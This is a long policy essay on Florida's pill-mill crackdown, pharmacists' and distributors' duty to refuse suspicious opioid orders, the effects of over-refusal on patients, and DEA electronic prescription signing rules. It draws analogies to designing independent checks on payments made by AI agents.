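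But on-site sales accounted for only a small share of Florida's oxycodone. Stains, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Changes in the Distribution of Hydrocodone and Oxycodone in Florida*, used DEA shipment records to show that doctors and other practitioners received 2.8% of the state's oxycodone by weight in 2006 and 10.9% in 2009. Pharmacies received most of the rest, so even at the height of the problem a pharmacist was involved in the sale of most oxycodone in Florida. Some of these pharmacists worked with the clinics. Mizushima, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Regulating quasi-legal markets*, cite accounts of clinics that sent customers to small local pharmacies in return for kickbacks and avoided the big chains.

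Many clinics also took care to look respectable. They commonly allowed each patient only one visit a month, and one large clinic never booked appointments less than 28 days apart. Customers who wanted more pills went to several clinics, so each clinic's records could look moderate.

It is uncertain how much of the diverted supply came from pill mills. Rastegar argues in *Prescription Monitoring Program and "Pill Mill" Laws Have Had Modest Effects* that most of the opioids behind the epidemic came from elsewhere, because people who divert drugs generally get them from a single prescriber. That may be true nationally, but it is less plausible for oxycodone in Florida. In 2010, pharmacies there received oxycodone and hydrocodone equivalent to 48 ten-milligram oxycodone tablets per resident. Hillsborough County's figure was three times as high, and its main city, Tampa, had 103 pain clinics.

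### The crackdown of 2010 to 2012

Florida and the federal government responded with a series of measures over two and a half years.

| Date | Measure |
|---|---|
| January 2010 | Pain clinics must register with the state |
| February 2010 | DEA and Florida police begin a joint investigation, Operation Pill Nation |
| October 2010 | Florida expands its clinic rules and limits many clinics to selling 72 hours' supply |
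| February 2011 | Police and federal agents raid clinics across the state |
| July 2011 | Florida bans doctors from dispensing Schedule II and III drugs from their offices |
| September 2011 | Pharmacies and other dispensers must start reporting sales to the new state database |
| July 2012 | Florida tightens its rules for wholesale distributors |

Drug overdose deaths in Florida had risen from 1,804 in 2003 to 2,905 in 2009. (A table in the same paper by Johnson and colleagues has slightly higher counts, 1,829 and 2,960.) Deaths peaked at 3,201 in 2010 and fell 16.7% to 2,666 in 2012. Deaths involving oxycodone fell by more than half, from 1,516 to 735. By 2013 about 250 pain clinics had closed, and none of the country's top 100 oxycodone-dispensing doctors was still in Florida.

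### Which measure worked

Johnson and colleagues think that the crackdown reduced deaths but that nobody can determine how much each measure contributed. Their half-yearly figures show a steady decline from 2011, with no sudden drop after any one date.

In August 2010, in the middle of the crackdown, Purdue replaced OxyContin with a version that was harder to crush or dissolve. This probably does not fully explain the fall in oxycodone deaths, because most of the fall came more than a year later. The change also did not affect ordinary quick-release oxycodone, which clinics could still sell.

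Johnson and colleagues note that deaths involving alprazolam (Xanax), which the clinics often prescribed with oxycodone, also fell by about a third. This is weaker evidence than it seems against the reformulation as the main cause, because the fall was entirely in deaths to which oxycodone also contributed. Alprazolam contributed to 981 deaths in 2010, 627 of them with oxycodone, and to 639 in 2012, 244 of them with oxycodone. Alprazolam deaths without oxycodone rose from 354 to 395.

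Prescription numbers are better evidence. Between 2010 and 2012, prescriptions fell by 25% for carisoprodol, a muscle relaxant often included in the clinics' standard mixture, and by 11% for alprazolam. Closing the clinics would reduce prescriptions for both drugs, whereas a change to OxyContin gives doctors no obvious reason to prescribe less of either.

The database was probably not the main reason opioid deaths fell. Stains and colleagues cite a study that associated it with a 25% reduction in these deaths between 2010 and 2012. But dispensers didn't have to report to it until September 2011, when deaths were already falling, and hardly any doctors used it in its first year.

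Stains and colleagues point out that opioid sales also fell after 2010 in Delaware, Maryland and Virginia, though these states had started their databases in different years. Some of Florida's decline would probably have happened anyway, so its before-and-after figures overstate the crackdown's effect.

*Opioid overdose deaths and Florida's crackdown on pill mills* (Kennedy-Hendricks, Richey and colleagues, 2016) compares Florida with North Carolina and estimates that Florida's laws and raids prevented 1,029 deaths from prescription opioids over 34 months. The gap between actual and expected deaths grew from 0.6 per 100,000 people in 2010 to 3.0 in 2012. But a single comparison state is a weak basis for the estimate. If the new OxyContin had a larger effect in Florida than in North Carolina, this method would attribute some of that effect to the crackdown.

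Lainie Rutkow and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they compared Florida with Georgia between July 2010 and September 2012. The number of opioid prescriptions in Florida fell by only 1.4% after the clinic law and the database, according to Drug Topics' *Study*. Rastegar gives the estimated reduction as the equivalent of 500,000 five-milligram hydrocodone tablets a month. By the usual conversion, which counts oxycodone as one and a half times as strong as hydrocodone, Cadet prescribed that much in three days like the one on the security video. The researchers followed a fixed group of prescribers and retail pharmacies, so they probably missed most of what the clinics sold on site, as well as clinics that closed. Their result is therefore closer to the effect on other prescribers and pharmacies.

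The best evidence comes from comparing several states. Mizushima and colleagues studied nine, including Florida, that passed pain-clinic laws between 2010 and 2016. They adjusted for how common OxyContin misuse had been in each state, which should remove much of the effect of its reformulation. After the laws, deaths involving prescription opioids were 21.5% lower than expected. Penn LDI's *Securing Abandoned Houses May Prevent Fatal Opioid Overdoses* reports that opioid shipments to practitioners fell by 74%. Shipments to independent pharmacies also seem to have fallen, while those to chain pharmacies hardly changed. A general decline in prescribing should have affected the chains too, so this suggests that the laws reached the pill mills and their partners.

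The crackdown probably caused a good part of Florida's fall in deaths. The ban on office sales is unlikely to have done this alone, because practitioners never received more than about a tenth of the oxycodone, and the total amount reaching the state fell by 69% between 2010 and 2014. Pharmacies must have sold much less too, presumably because closed clinics were no longer sending them customers. But pills sold at the clinics may have caused far more than their share of deaths, in which case the ban mattered more than their share of the market suggests.

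### Where sellers and buyers went

When one channel closes, buyers or sellers may move to another, a shift called displacement. Hull (2015), in *United States of America versus Najam Azmat*, describes a case. Adelard LeFrancois worked at a pain clinic in Boca Raton that sold customers 28 days' supply at a time. The clinic had no malpractice insurance, so the October 2010 rules limited it to 72 hours' supply, and people from other states would not travel for so few pills. LeFrancois recruited several co-workers and opened a clinic in Garden City, Georgia, in February 2011. Georgia had no pain-clinic law until 2013.

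The new clinic required each patient to have a recent MRI scan and a urine test, but the urine test was meant to show that the patient already had oxycodone in their body. When a local narcotics agent said that the clinic lacked basic medical equipment, LeFrancois bought some, which he later agreed served as props.

Even so, the move had limited success. The clinic never sold drugs on site, so its customers needed a pharmacy, and pharmacies began refusing prescriptions from its first doctor, Najam Azmat. Two other doctors whom LeFrancois tried to hire reported the clinic to the authorities. DEA agents searched it in May, three months after it opened.

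Many buyers stayed where they were and switched drugs. Between 2010 and 2012, Florida's deaths involving morphine rose from 262 to 414, and those involving hydromorphone, another strong opioid, rose from 60 to 176. Prescriptions for both drugs also increased. Heroin deaths rose from 48 to 108, and the true increase may have been larger, because heroin breaks down into morphine and some heroin deaths look like morphine deaths. Still, deaths involving opioid painkillers as a whole fell by 668, so at this stage the switch offset only part of the gain.

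Nationally, the reformulation of OxyContin seems to have caused much more displacement. In *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018) compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before the change. In states where it had been more common, misuse fell more afterwards, but heroin deaths also rose more. In an earlier version, they estimated that the reformulation could explain up to 80% of the national rise in heroin deaths after 2010.

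In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2019) found that opioid use stopped rising in August 2010 and that heroin deaths began climbing the following month, faster where heroin had been easier to get. They estimate that each opioid death prevented by the reformulation was replaced by a heroin death. In their review, *The evolving epidemiology of opioid use disorder*, Mandapati, Cardenas Tovar and colleagues (2026) accept that the reformulation may have led a limited share of people already at risk to start using heroin, but warn against treating it as the sole cause.

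Heroin-associated deaths in Miami-Dade County rose by 826% between 2011 and 2016, according to *Hospital admissions among people who inject opioids following syringe services program implementation* (Bornstein, Coye and colleagues, 2020). Fentanyl deaths across Florida were 50 times higher in 2021 than in 2010. In 2022 the state recorded 7,827 overdose deaths, almost three times as many as in 2012.

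The crackdown doesn't explain all of this, because fentanyl spread through much of the country, including states that never had many pill mills. Florida ranked 13th among the states for opioid overdose deaths in 2010 and 18th for all overdose deaths in 2022. The two measures differ, but they don't suggest that Florida did worse than the rest of the country.

Mizushima and colleagues found no sign that pain-clinic laws pushed people towards illegal drugs. An earlier study of the same laws had found more deaths from heroin and synthetic opioids. Mizushima and colleagues attribute the difference to the comparison states. Fentanyl arrived later in the West, and nearly all the states with pain-clinic laws are in the East, so including western states makes fentanyl's effects look like effects of the laws. When they added the western states to their analysis, the estimate for illegal opioids changed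 from a decrease to a 10% increase, though neither was clearly distinguishable from zero. Their explanation is sensible, but the result deserves limited weight because its direction depends on the choice of comparison states.

The laws and the reformulation may have had different effects. A reformulation immediately makes a drug less useful to people who are already dependent on it. Closing clinics does this too, but it may also prevent some people from becoming dependent. Powell worked on both lines of research, so the contrast is unlikely to come from a disagreement between two groups of researchers.

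### What prosecutors must prove

The American Pain trial shows how hard it can be to convict a registered doctor. Castronuovo admitted in court that he had kept working at the clinic although he knew its operations were illegal, and he had called the patients "junkies" and "pillbillies". After a 31-day trial, the jury acquitted Castronuovo and Cadet of every drug charge, including charges over patients' deaths. It convicted them only of conspiring to launder money, for which Cadet received six and a half years and Castronuovo eighteen months. Robreno explains that the jury could have decided that other doctors at the clinics were dealing drugs and that these two knowingly took a share of the proceeds.

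Azmat was arguably more careful than Cadet. He worked at the Georgia clinic for less than a month and sent 42 of his 238 patients away without drugs. LeFrancois fired him mainly because he prescribed less than customers expected and pharmacies were refusing to fill his prescriptions. A different jury convicted Azmat on all 51 counts, and he was sentenced to more than eleven years in prison.

The Supreme Court considered the question of a doctor's knowledge in *Ruan v. United States* (2022). As *Doctors and Pain Patients Avoid Ruan in the Supreme Court* recounts, the case joined the appeals of two doctors, Xiulu Ruan and Shakeel Khan. Ruan was a pain specialist who co-owned a clinic and a pharmacy in Mobile, Alabama. Both men challenged their trial judges' jury instructions on the state of mind needed for a conviction.

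The Controlled Substances Act makes it a crime to "knowingly or intentionally" distribute a controlled drug, "except as authorized". Doctors know when they are prescribing a drug, so the dispute was whether they must also know that the prescription is unauthorised. The Court required knowledge or intent. It rejected the government's proposed lower standard, under which a doctor would be guilty if they had not made an objectively reasonable, good-faith effort to follow proper practice. Guilt would then have depended on what a hypothetical reasonable doctor would have thought.

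Prosecutors can still prove knowledge indirectly, and the more unreasonable a doctor's claimed belief is, the less likely a jury is to accept it. Cadet's false supplier forms are useful evidence for this. A five-minute appointment could be bad medicine, but it is harder to explain why an honest doctor would lie about how many patients came from other states. Azmat told an investigator that he believed his work was legitimate, which would be directly relevant to his guilt under *Ruan*. But he also called the clinic "[a] pill mill or pain management clinic" in the same interview, so his claim might not have saved him.

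### Registered agents and other channels

None of this research concerns software, but it seems reasonable to infer that an AI agent's valid registration is little evidence that a particular act is legitimate. George paid for doctors' licences separately from their work, and the doctors were replaceable. The Georgia clinic had a new doctor soon after it fired Azmat, and a Tampa pill mill described in an Eleventh Circuit (2023) ruling had two medical directors in succession. An approved agent's credentials would probably be even easier to rent out, because one set could serve thousands of customers at once.

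Registration is still worth having. Pain-clinic laws consist largely of rules about who may own a clinic, who may work there and when inspectors may visit, and the evidence for them is some of the best in this area. They seem to work partly by separating the decision to prescribe from the profit on the pills. An equivalent rule for agents would govern who carries out the action. If the vendor of a building firm's payment agent also ran the payment service and earned a fee on each transfer, it would profit from the agent's decisions to pay, much as a clinic with its own stock of oxycodone profits from its prescriptions. An outside bank would at least have no stake in those decisions.

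Florida's experience also suggests that requiring permission in one channel can push demand into another that doesn't require it. If banks required a permit for every payment by an agent, some users might give the agent their own passwords so it could pass as a person, or move their money to a service that didn't require permits. How much this matters depends on which checks remain in the new channel. LeFrancois escaped Florida's rules by crossing a state line, but his customers still needed a pharmacist, whereas people who switched to heroin needed no one's permission. A permit for agents would therefore be hardest to evade if it were checked at a step common to every route, such as when the receiving bank accepts the money.

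## Pharmacists and distributors as the second check

Even at the height of Florida's pill mills, pharmacies sold most of the state's oxycodone. A pharmacist could have refused to fill each prescription, and a distributor could have refused to restock the pharmacy. American law gives both a duty to refuse, though the pharmacist checks prescriptions and the distributor checks the pharmacy's orders.

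The pharmacist's corresponding responsibility applies to a single prescription. A distributor sees only a pharmacy's orders for stock, not the prescriptions or patients behind them. Another regulation, 21 CFR 1301.74(b), requires it to "design and operate a system" that identifies suspicious orders, including those of unusual size or frequency and those that depart substantially from a normal pattern. In *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, Pillard (2017) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that a distributor must report a suspicious order to DEA and then either decline to ship it or investigate. If it investigates, it may ship the order only if it concludes that the drugs are unlikely to be diverted.

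### Two drugstores in Sanford

The DEA's decision in *Holiday CVS, L.L.C.* (2012) concerns two CVS stores in Sanford, Florida. The government's expert, pharmacy professor Paul Doering, reviewed the stores' sales and described the warning signs, which pharmacists call red flags.

| Warning sign | Example from the Sanford stores |
|---|---|
| Distance | Doctors' offices were typically 200 miles or more away, and many patients gave addresses in Kentucky or Tennessee |
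| Cash | On one day, six Kentucky residents with prescriptions from one West Palm Beach doctor all paid cash |
| Identical orders | On another day, four Kentucky residents each got 180 oxycodone tablets of 30 milligrams from the same doctor |
| Odd combinations | Four patients of one doctor each got oxycodone in two strengths, plus alprazolam |
| Arrival together | Three Tennessee residents, two with the same surname and address, had prescription numbers close in sequence |

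A pharmacist can sometimes settle a doubt by checking the patient's identification or phoning the doctor, but phoning doesn't help if the doctor is part of the scheme. Doering testified that for some of these prescriptions no explanation could have been good enough, and DEA agreed. In a later decision, DEA stated the general rule that a pharmacist must resolve a red flag conclusively before dispensing, and that some prescriptions can't be dispensed at all.

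CVS objected that Doering had called the red flags unresolvable on only about fifty of more than 25,000 prescriptions, and that no published guidance said a red flag could be unresolvable. The point about guidance has some force, but the stores' own staff do not seem to have been in much doubt. In October 2011 the pharmacist in charge of one store told investigators that each morning she set a limit on how many oxycodone prescriptions it would fill. Customers began arriving at 8:02 a.m., and once the store reached the limit, staff falsely told everyone else that it was out of stock. She said she had to keep some tablets for her "real pain patients".

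An investigator asked why she filled prescriptions for the others. She replied that she had no training in diagnosis and that the pharmacy should be able to trust a prescription from a doctor with a state licence and a DEA registration. When the investigator suggested that customers might be selling the pills, she said she knew.

Her limit reduced the number of tablets sold, but it favored customers who came early. She also treated a doctor's registration as proof that each prescription was proper, when pharmacists have a duty to check that themselves. The stores did not check registrations reliably either. DEA revoked one doctor's registration effective January 18, 2011, but the two stores then filled 45 of that doctor's controlled-drug prescriptions, some as late as September. CVS said that its pharmacists relied on a company-wide computer system that was updated with government data once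 a week. DEA accepted that a delay of about a week might excuse a few sales after a registration expired, but not months of sales after it had published a revocation.

DEA investigators met CVS officials about diversion in December 2010 and August 2011, according to the agency's *Holiday CVS Final Order Reveals Gross Negligence By Two CVS Pharmacies* (2012). The agency suspended both stores' registrations in February 2012 and later revoked them.

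### Who owns the pharmacy

*Retail Pharmacies and Drug Diversion during the Opioid Epidemic* (Janssen and Zhang, 2023) found that independent pharmacies dispensed, on average, 39.1% more opioids and 60.5% more OxyContin than chain pharmacies. A working paper with the same title (Janssen and Zhang, 2020) gives slightly different figures and explains the method in detail. It used the DEA's shipment records for 2006 to 2012 to compare pharmacies within the same ZIP code, and counted a business as independent if it had no more than three stores.

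Nationally, independents made up 47% of pharmacies and dispensed 45% of prescription opioids, so the average independent did not sell more than the average chain store. Independents sold more only when compared with chain stores in the same area.

Even then, an independent pharmacy might sell more opioids because it has better service or a more convenient location. To test this, Janssen and Zhang looked at independent pharmacies that chains had bought. In the working paper, these stores dispensed 31.7% less opioid medicine and 43% less OxyContin after the purchase. This rules out location as the explanation, but not necessarily service, since a chain may drive away honest patients as well as dishonest ones.

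The 2010 switch to harder-to-crush OxyContin made it possible to separate medical sales from diverted ones. If the new tablets worked as well for pain and cost the same, only diverted sales should have fallen. After the switch, the gap in sales between independent pharmacies and chains narrowed sharply, almost entirely because independents sold less. The working paper attributes about half of the OxyContin gap to diversion, and the published version attributes at least a third. The lower figure is probably safer, because the estimate would be too high if some ordinary patients also gave up the new tablets.

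Janssen and Zhang trace the difference to competition and to whether the pharmacist owns the store. An owner keeps the profit from a doubtful sale, while an employee of a chain mostly doesn't. A large chain may also have more to lose if the DEA catches it, and in the working paper small chains behaved more like independents. Information also played some part, since four states made pharmacists check the prescription database during the period, and this narrowed the OxyContin gap by about 15%.

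In the working paper, each additional competitor nearby was associated with higher OxyContin sales, mostly at independents and only before the tablets changed. This is perhaps the more awkward finding, because economists usually expect competition to improve service. A customer refused by one pharmacy can go to another, so the first pharmacy loses a sale and the refusal may not prevent the purchase. Burton and Churchill, in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, found a similar pattern when states passed pill-mill laws. Pharmacies in those states lost sales and jobs, most of all standalone stores in competitive areas, while pharmacies just across the border in states without such laws gained both.

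On average, then, non-chain pharmacies judged prescriptions less independently than chain pharmacies did. But the Sanford stores show that chain ownership doesn't guarantee good judgment.

### Held orders at Masters Pharmaceutical

Masters Pharmaceutical distributed medicines to pharmacies across the United States. In 2008 the DEA accused it of supplying hydrocodone to rogue internet pharmacies and failing to report their suspicious orders. Masters settled the next year, paid $500,000 and promised to build a system to detect such orders.

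As Pillard describes it, the system consisted of a computer program and a written procedure for staff. For each controlled drug, the program set a pharmacy's limit at the highest number of doses the pharmacy had ordered in any of the previous six calendar months. If the pharmacy's orders in any 30-day period went over the limit, the program held the latest order. It also held an order if the pharmacy was ordering more often than in any of those six months, or at times that didn't fit its usual pattern.

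Suppose a pharmacy's highest monthly total was 10,000 oxycodone tablets. If it has ordered 9,500 in the past 30 days and asks for 1,000 more, the program holds the new order. This rule is easy to automate, but it compares the pharmacy only with its own past. A pharmacy that had been supplying a pill mill's customers for six months would have a higher limit because of those sales. If staff released an oversized order, the new total would presumably become the limit for later months.

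Staff were supposed to assess what the program couldn't. For every held order, they had to phone the pharmacy for an explanation, write it down and verify it independently. They also had to get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the latest month and review the pharmacy's file, including notes from any visits. They could ship the order if everything was consistent with a legitimate business. Otherwise they had to report it to the DEA and refuse it.

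DEA reviewed the files on several Florida pharmacies and concluded that on hundreds of occasions Masters had neither reported a held order nor followed the procedure. Employees deleted some orders. They reduced others until they no longer triggered a hold, then shipped them. They released others in full, with no record that anyone had phoned the pharmacy. When they did phone, they accepted almost any explanation. City View Pharmacy said it served two small nursing homes, and there is no record that anyone asked for the homes' names. Medical Plaza Pharmacy said there were 60 doctors in its building, and nobody asked what kind of medicine they practised. Employees sometimes justified an order by saying it was within the pharmacy's limit, even though the program had held it for exceeding that limit. They often filled orders while noting that they did so "with reservation".

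Pillard accepts that reducing orders may have limited the supply of oxycodone but holds that it defeated the reporting rule. A pharmacy's attempt to buy far too much is evidence about the pharmacy. DEA can combine reports of such attempts from along the whole supply chain, but only if it receives them, and a trimmed order looks normal to everyone who sees it later.

The legal argument was mostly about the word "suspicious". The administrative judge who first heard the case thought Masters had to report a held order only if its staff decided the pharmacy was likely to be diverting drugs. By that standard, Masters had failed just once. The head of DEA overruled the judge, reasoning that a suspicion needs far less evidence than a likelihood, so every held order was suspicious until staff had dispelled the suspicion. DEA revoked the company's registration.

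The appeals court upheld the revocation in 2017. It considered an order that broke a six-month trend "unusual" in the ordinary sense of the word. Masters argued that its program also flagged many innocent orders. This weakened its case, because the staff procedure would then have been the company's only way to tell innocent orders from suspicious ones, and staff routinely hadn't followed it. Masters also complained that DEA had invented new duties to investigate. The court replied that a distributor can report a suspicious order and refuse to fill it, and must investigate only if it wants to make the sale. Because the failures to report were enough to justify revocation, the court did not have to decide whether Masters had also broken the rule on shipping.

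The court reviewed DEA's findings under a very deferential standard, and Masters' chief compliance officer had testified that staff investigated every held order, including the ones they changed or deleted. But if they did, the lack of records is hard to explain, particularly since the company had told DEA it kept them permanently.

### Paid by the order

Masters had already paid a penalty for much the same failing, and so had McKesson, one of the country's three largest distributors. DEA's *McKesson Agrees To Pay Record $150 Million Settlement* (2017) says that McKesson had paid $13.25 million in 2008 over similar violations. The $150 million settlement also required it to suspend sales of controlled drugs from distribution centres in four states for several years. In DEA's *Morris & Dickson Co., LLC; Decision and Order* (2023), the agency found "long-term, egregious failures" at another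 distributor, which it had accused of not reporting thousands of unusually large orders for oxycodone and hydrocodone.

A distributor that refuses an order loses the sale at once and may lose the customer to a rival. If it ships, other people bear most of the harm, and any penalty comes years later. Such a company may not need to break its own rules, because it can write looser ones. The Justice Department alleges in a lawsuit that AmerisourceBergen, another of the big three, brought in a new monitoring program in 2014 that sharply cut its reports to DEA. The department also alleges that the program generally flagged an order only if it was unusual in both size and pattern, and that the company knew this would mean fewer reports. The regulation leaves distributors to design their own systems, and their trade group, quoted in Chain Drug Review, says that DEA has historically given little guidance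 on what counts as suspicious.

In 2022 the three companies, which also include Cardinal Health, reached a final national settlement with most of the states. *Injunctive Relief* (2022), the part of the agreement that governs their conduct for the next ten years, is meant to separate the checker from the seller. Compliance staff may not report to the sales department. Salespeople may not set a pharmacy's limit, and they can't lose pay because the compliance team cut off a customer. They also may not earn commission based on targets for controlled drugs, though a bonus can still depend on total sales, including controlled drugs. These rules are sensible and address the kind of pressure that may have been at work at Masters, but the company as a whole still earns money only when it ships.

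### Three distributors, one pharmacy

Even a distributor with no financial interest in an order would have had trouble judging it, because a pharmacy can buy from several distributors. If three distributors each set a limit of 10,000 oxycodone tablets a month for the same pharmacy, it can order 9,000 from each and receive 27,000 without any distributor's program holding an order.

DEA could see the total in ARCOS, its shipment database. But Pharmaceutical Commerce's *Regulation enables better coordination of where opioids are going* explains that the agency did not share the data with wholesalers and held each one responsible for monitoring its own orders. Distributors were therefore responsible for stopping orders without seeing the total, and DEA, which could see it, was not involved when an order came in. The SUPPORT Act, a 2018 federal law, partly changed this. A distributor can now look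 up how many others supplied a prospective customer, and how much each sold, over the latest six months of available data, but not the sellers' names. This should help a distributor decide whether to take on a pharmacy, but it doesn't show what the pharmacy is ordering elsewhere today.

The 2022 settlement goes further. It requires the three companies to create a clearinghouse, a shared database through which, according to the National Opioid Settlement website, each must take account of the others' shipments as well as its own. The request for bids, Clearinghouse Advisory Panel's *Controlled Substance Data Clearinghouse* (2022), lays out the plan in stages:

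- Phase 1, due in November 2023, would collect the three companies' sales, daily or nearly so, along with the names of pharmacies they had dropped or turned away over controlled drugs. Each company could see a pharmacy's total orders across all distributors, but not who had sold what.
- Phase 2-A, tentatively due in February 2025, would add other distributors and pharmacies that run their own warehouses.
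- Phase 2-B, tentatively due in November 2025, might let the clearinghouse itself set limits and check orders before shipment, then tell the distributor whether to ship, hold or block.

Phase 2-B would be a real change because it would move the decision from a seller to a body that can see the total. That body would still not be wholly separate from the sellers, who sit on the advisory panel with the states.

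There is little public sign that any of this is running. In August 2026, McKesson still stated on its website that the companies "agreed to fund" the clearinghouse and that it "will be used" to collect and analyse data. That page may be out of date, and a database of confidential sales could operate without publicity. But when state pharmacy regulators discussed distributors' limits in September 2025, they described each distributor setting its own, with no standard way to request an increase. At least the shared limits of Phase 2-B seem likely to be late, and they may never arrive, because they were only a possibility in the plan.

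### Refusing too much

After the settlement, distributors started refusing more orders. AmerisourceBergen (2022) told its customers that it would flag more order lines and automatically cancel and report every line it flagged. This would have prevented what happened at Masters, where employees quietly trimmed and released held orders. It also seems to give a pharmacy with a good explanation less chance of getting a flagged order filled.

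Distributors' limits also apply to buprenorphine, which treats opioid addiction, because it is itself an opioid and a Schedule III controlled substance. A Congressional Research Service note on the settlements (2025) mentions reports that these limits made some pharmacies hesitant to order buprenorphine or fill prescriptions for it. NCJA's *Patients find it hard to get drugs under opioid settlement*, which summarises New York Times reporting, describes patients across the country who had difficulty getting medicines for anxiety and attention deficit disorder as well as addiction.

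The fullest account of distributors' limits on pharmacy orders is the National Association of Boards of Pharmacy's *Report of the Task Force to Review Increasing Access to Medications* (2025). Pharmacies generally don't know their limits, and distributors sometimes reject orders without saying why. Many pharmacists blame the DEA or their state board for the limits, but DEA officials told the task force that the agency doesn't set them and couldn't advise on them. Task force members said that distributors had come to be seen as a "pseudo-regulatory agency" that makes decisions without due process. They also pointed out that a lapse in addiction treatment can be fatal.

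The warning signs in the settlement are similar to those in the Sanford case. They include the share of customers paying cash, patients from outside the area, and a high proportion of controlled drugs among a pharmacy's orders. At Sanford, several of these signs appeared together on prescriptions for large amounts of oxycodone. When each sign is measured separately at every pharmacy, it also catches other people, such as patients who travel a long way because the nearest pharmacy closed or whose prescriber works by video from another state. Some pharmacies turn such patients away or refuse cash for buprenorphine. To make their proportion of controlled drugs look lower, some make patients transfer all their other prescriptions, and pharmacies may also order extra uncontrolled products. Once pharmacies knew what was being measured, they had reason to improve their figures in ways that harmed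 honest patients and did not necessarily reduce diversion.

The task force met for two days and gave no count of patients turned away. Its members came from state boards, which regulate pharmacies and have less reason than pharmacies to complain about lost sales. It is therefore fairly credible that the problem exists, but its size is unknown.

There is more research on what happens when patients lose opioids they already take. Langford and Chiu (2025), in *Opioid deprescribing*, review the effects of a 2016 federal guideline on prescribing opioids for chronic pain. Some policies turned the guideline's dose and duration thresholds into hard limits, which was not their purpose, and this encouraged doctors to cut doses abruptly or stop treatment. The review cites research linking these changes to patients losing their care, and to more suicides and illicit opioid use. Doctors may have been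 quicker to cut off patients who were already in trouble, which could make the harm look larger than it was. Langford and Chiu also report that when doctors tailor dose reductions to the patient, opioid use generally falls without worsening pain or physical function. The harm seems to come largely from applying the thresholds without considering the individual patient.

Refusing people who misuse the drugs can also cause harm. Gui, Qin and Xiao conclude in *Anatomy of Opioid Diversion* (2025) that aggressive crackdowns on pharmacies push a substantial portion of non-medical users to the black market, which may encourage the use of heroin and fentanyl.

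The penalties help explain why distributors and pharmacies now lean towards refusal. A distributor that ships a bad order can lose its registration or pay $150 million, whereas one that wrongly refuses a good order mostly loses a sale. The task force proposed some measures to offset this, including a faster way to request a higher limit and a rule against automatically withholding buprenorphine without an investigation. It also wanted distributors' reports to give more specific reasons than "order is of unusual size".

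### A second checker for an agent's payment

None of these cases involves software agents, but they suggest that the building firm's bank would need to be independent of the sale to act as a real check on the agent's $4,800 payment. A bank that charged a fee for each completed agent payment would be in the same position as a distributor, and if firms could easily switch to a less strict bank, it would also be like a pharmacy with a competitor next door. Charging a flat fee, or the same fee for each check whether or not the payment goes through, would remove the bank's fee incentive to approve payments, but it could still lose customers to a less strict bank.

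The bank would also need to see the firm's total payments across all its banks, because an agent with accounts at three banks could divide its payments among them, just as a pharmacy can divide its orders among distributors. The clearinghouse plan suggests that banks could share a running total for each firm without revealing which bank handled what. The total should include payments that a bank refused or that the agent withdrew and reduced, because Masters' employees erased evidence of this kind.

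A duty to refuse would have to start at suspicion. Suppliers often change their accounts for honest reasons, so if the bank had to act only when theft was likely, it would probably pay most forged invoices. The bank could hold the $4,800 and have someone phone the supplier. The number would have to come from older records, because calling the one on the invoice would be like asking a pill-mill doctor whether his prescription is genuine.

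Finally, the bank would have to face a penalty for letting a suspicious payment through. Some distributors may have come to treat fines as a running cost, so the penalty would have to be too large for the bank to do the same. If the bank were penalised only for letting payments through, the buprenorphine problem would probably recur, with honest firms unable to pay their suppliers and no one willing to say why. The bank could therefore also owe the firm a specific reason and a decision by a fixed time. It should probably give the reason to a person at the firm and not to the agent, which might otherwise retry just under the limit.

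## Electronic signatures and the limits of delegation

A pharmacist has to know that a doctor really wrote an order for oxycodone before judging whether it makes medical sense. On paper, odd handwriting or a misspelled drug name sometimes exposed a forgery. An electronic order lacks those clues because it has no handwriting and the doctor usually picks the drug from a menu. DEA's *Electronic Prescriptions for Controlled Substances* (2010), the rule that first allowed doctors to send orders for controlled drugs electronically, replaced those clues with a series of software checks.

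Some electronic prescribing services of the time let people enrol online as doctors without checking who they were. Most relied on passwords, which people sharing a clinic's computers could easily watch one another type. Each prescription typically passed through three to five companies on its way to a pharmacy, and the pharmacy couldn't tell whether one of them had changed it. A doctor could therefore falsely blame someone else for a bad prescription, and would have had trouble proving it when someone else really was responsible.

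### Signing an order for twenty tablets

Suppose the doctor wants to send the knee patient's prescription for twenty oxycodone tablets electronically. The rules for doing so are in part 1311 of Title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Electronic Prescriptions* (2010) gives the current text.

An outside company with federal approval must first confirm the doctor's identity. It can examine government photo identification in person, or check an identity number and a financial account number against other records. It then issues a signing credential through two separate channels, such as post and telephone. Patients, office staff and pharmacy staff routinely see doctors' registration numbers, and the identity check should stop them from using those numbers to pose as doctors. Hospitals may check their own doctors' identities, but only in person.

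The doctor can't sign with the credential until the practice turns on signing access, which takes two people. One enters the permission, and the other, who must be a DEA registrant, approves it with their own credential. At least one of them must also check the doctor's registration and state licence. An office manager therefore can't acquire signing rights alone, and a thief who uses false papers to get a credential still has to persuade a practice to grant access. The practice must withdraw access on the day it discovers that the doctor has lost the signing device, lost the registration or left the practice.

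DEA originally proposed that software companies check every doctor's registration weekly, but several objected, and the final rule made the practice responsible for the checks instead. DEA reasoned that colleagues would probably know about a doctor's legal trouble. It conceded that a doctor working alone could keep signing orders after losing a registration, although each order would be evidence of a crime. A pharmacy might not catch this either, as the CVS stores in Sanford showed.

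When the order is ready, the software must show the doctor its date, the patient's name, the drug, the strength, the quantity, the directions and the doctor's details. The doctor then marks the order as ready to sign. If anyone later changes 20 tablets to 200, the software must make the doctor review the order again. A doctor can sign several orders for one patient at once after marking each one, but must sign separately for each patient. This makes it harder for an employee to slip an extra order into a batch the doctor approves.

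With those details still on the screen, the doctor signs using two of three things: a password or something else only the doctor knows, a fingerprint or other physical feature, and a device separate from the computer. A colleague who has seen the password therefore still cannot sign without the device or the fingerprint. eCFR's *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription* requires a notice at this point warning the doctor that "you are legally signing the prescription(s)". Doctors may not lend the device or share the password, and a doctor who fails to keep them secure can lose their registration.

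The software then adds a digital signature, a code computed from the order's contents with a secret key. If the contents change, the code no longer matches. Any change to the required details after signing cancels the prescription. DEA did not try to regulate the companies that carry the order. Unless the doctor's own digital signature travels with the order, the pharmacy or the last company in the chain must sign the record on arrival. Investigators can then compare the two records to see whether the order changed on the way. This doesn't prevent tampering in transit, but it protects the doctor and the pharmacist from being blamed for it.

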